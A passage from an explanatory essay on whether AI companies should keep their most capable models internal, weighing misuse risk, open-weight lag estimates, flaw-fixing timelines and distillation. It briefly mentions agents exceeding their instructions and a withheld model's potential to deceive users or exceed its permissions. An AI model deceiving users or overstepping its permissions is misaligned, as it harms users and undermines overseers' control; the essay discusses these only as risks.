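A good counterargument is that internal use greatly reduces the number of people who can misuse a model. If one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack, there would be about 5,000 such people among 500 million public users, but only a 1 per cent chance of even one among 1,000 employees. The company can also vet its employees and log what they do. No filter on a public service comes close to that reduction. The benefit would be much smaller if somebody stole the weights, because the thief would have the model without the company's filters or monitoring.

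Limiting a model to internal use protects strongly against public misuse but only weakly against the model exceeding its instructions. That risk depends on how many tasks the model runs and what it can access, and even a few researchers can launch thousands of agents with access to powerful computers. The company also gives up whatever it would have learned from public use.

Some insiders favour a compromise in which companies keep the most capable models to themselves and offer products based on the models' work to the public. Mills notes that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well, because other people can check a proof without using the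 model that wrote it. A large computer program or a business plan would be harder to check. The companies would also still decide which problems the models worked on.

### How long can a company withhold an ability?

Withholding a model keeps an ability from the public only until somebody else releases a comparable model. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

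The lag may be longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks may understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. If that is true of Epoch AI's overall estimate, the overall lag is closer to eight months. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, according to the same analysis, because the people who run them may use outside providers to host open models, and a poorly hosted model can look weaker than it is.

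These figures don't measure how soon an open model could match Mythos Preview at finding software flaws. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. OpenAI announced its own Critical rating for Astra only five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview.

If an open model will match a withheld one after four months, a company that withholds its model for a year gets only four months of protection against misuse. Those months help only if people use them. If defenders had 10,000 flaws to fix and could repair 1,500 a month, 4,000 would remain for attackers with an open model to find after four months, and none after seven. Whether the lag is nearer four months or eight therefore matters a great deal to a programme like Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable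 5 only about two months after introducing Mythos Preview.

Keeping a model fully secret might also lengthen the lag beyond Epoch AI's average. Developers of open models can train on the answers of closed ones, a method called distillation, but they can't do this with a model that has no outside users. Nobody seems to have measured how much difference this makes. Critics of the Fable suspension worried instead that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The suspension lasted eighteen days, about a seventh of a four-month lead, but Anthropic would have lost that much only if its research had stopped as well.

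The lag is a weaker objection when a company withholds a model because of faults in the model's own behaviour. An open model with similar test scores will not necessarily deceive its users or exceed its permissions in the same way, so OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra could protect people from that model's faults indefinitely. If the concern is a dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws, a company's restrictions stop protecting the public once another developer publishes the weights of a model with the same skill.
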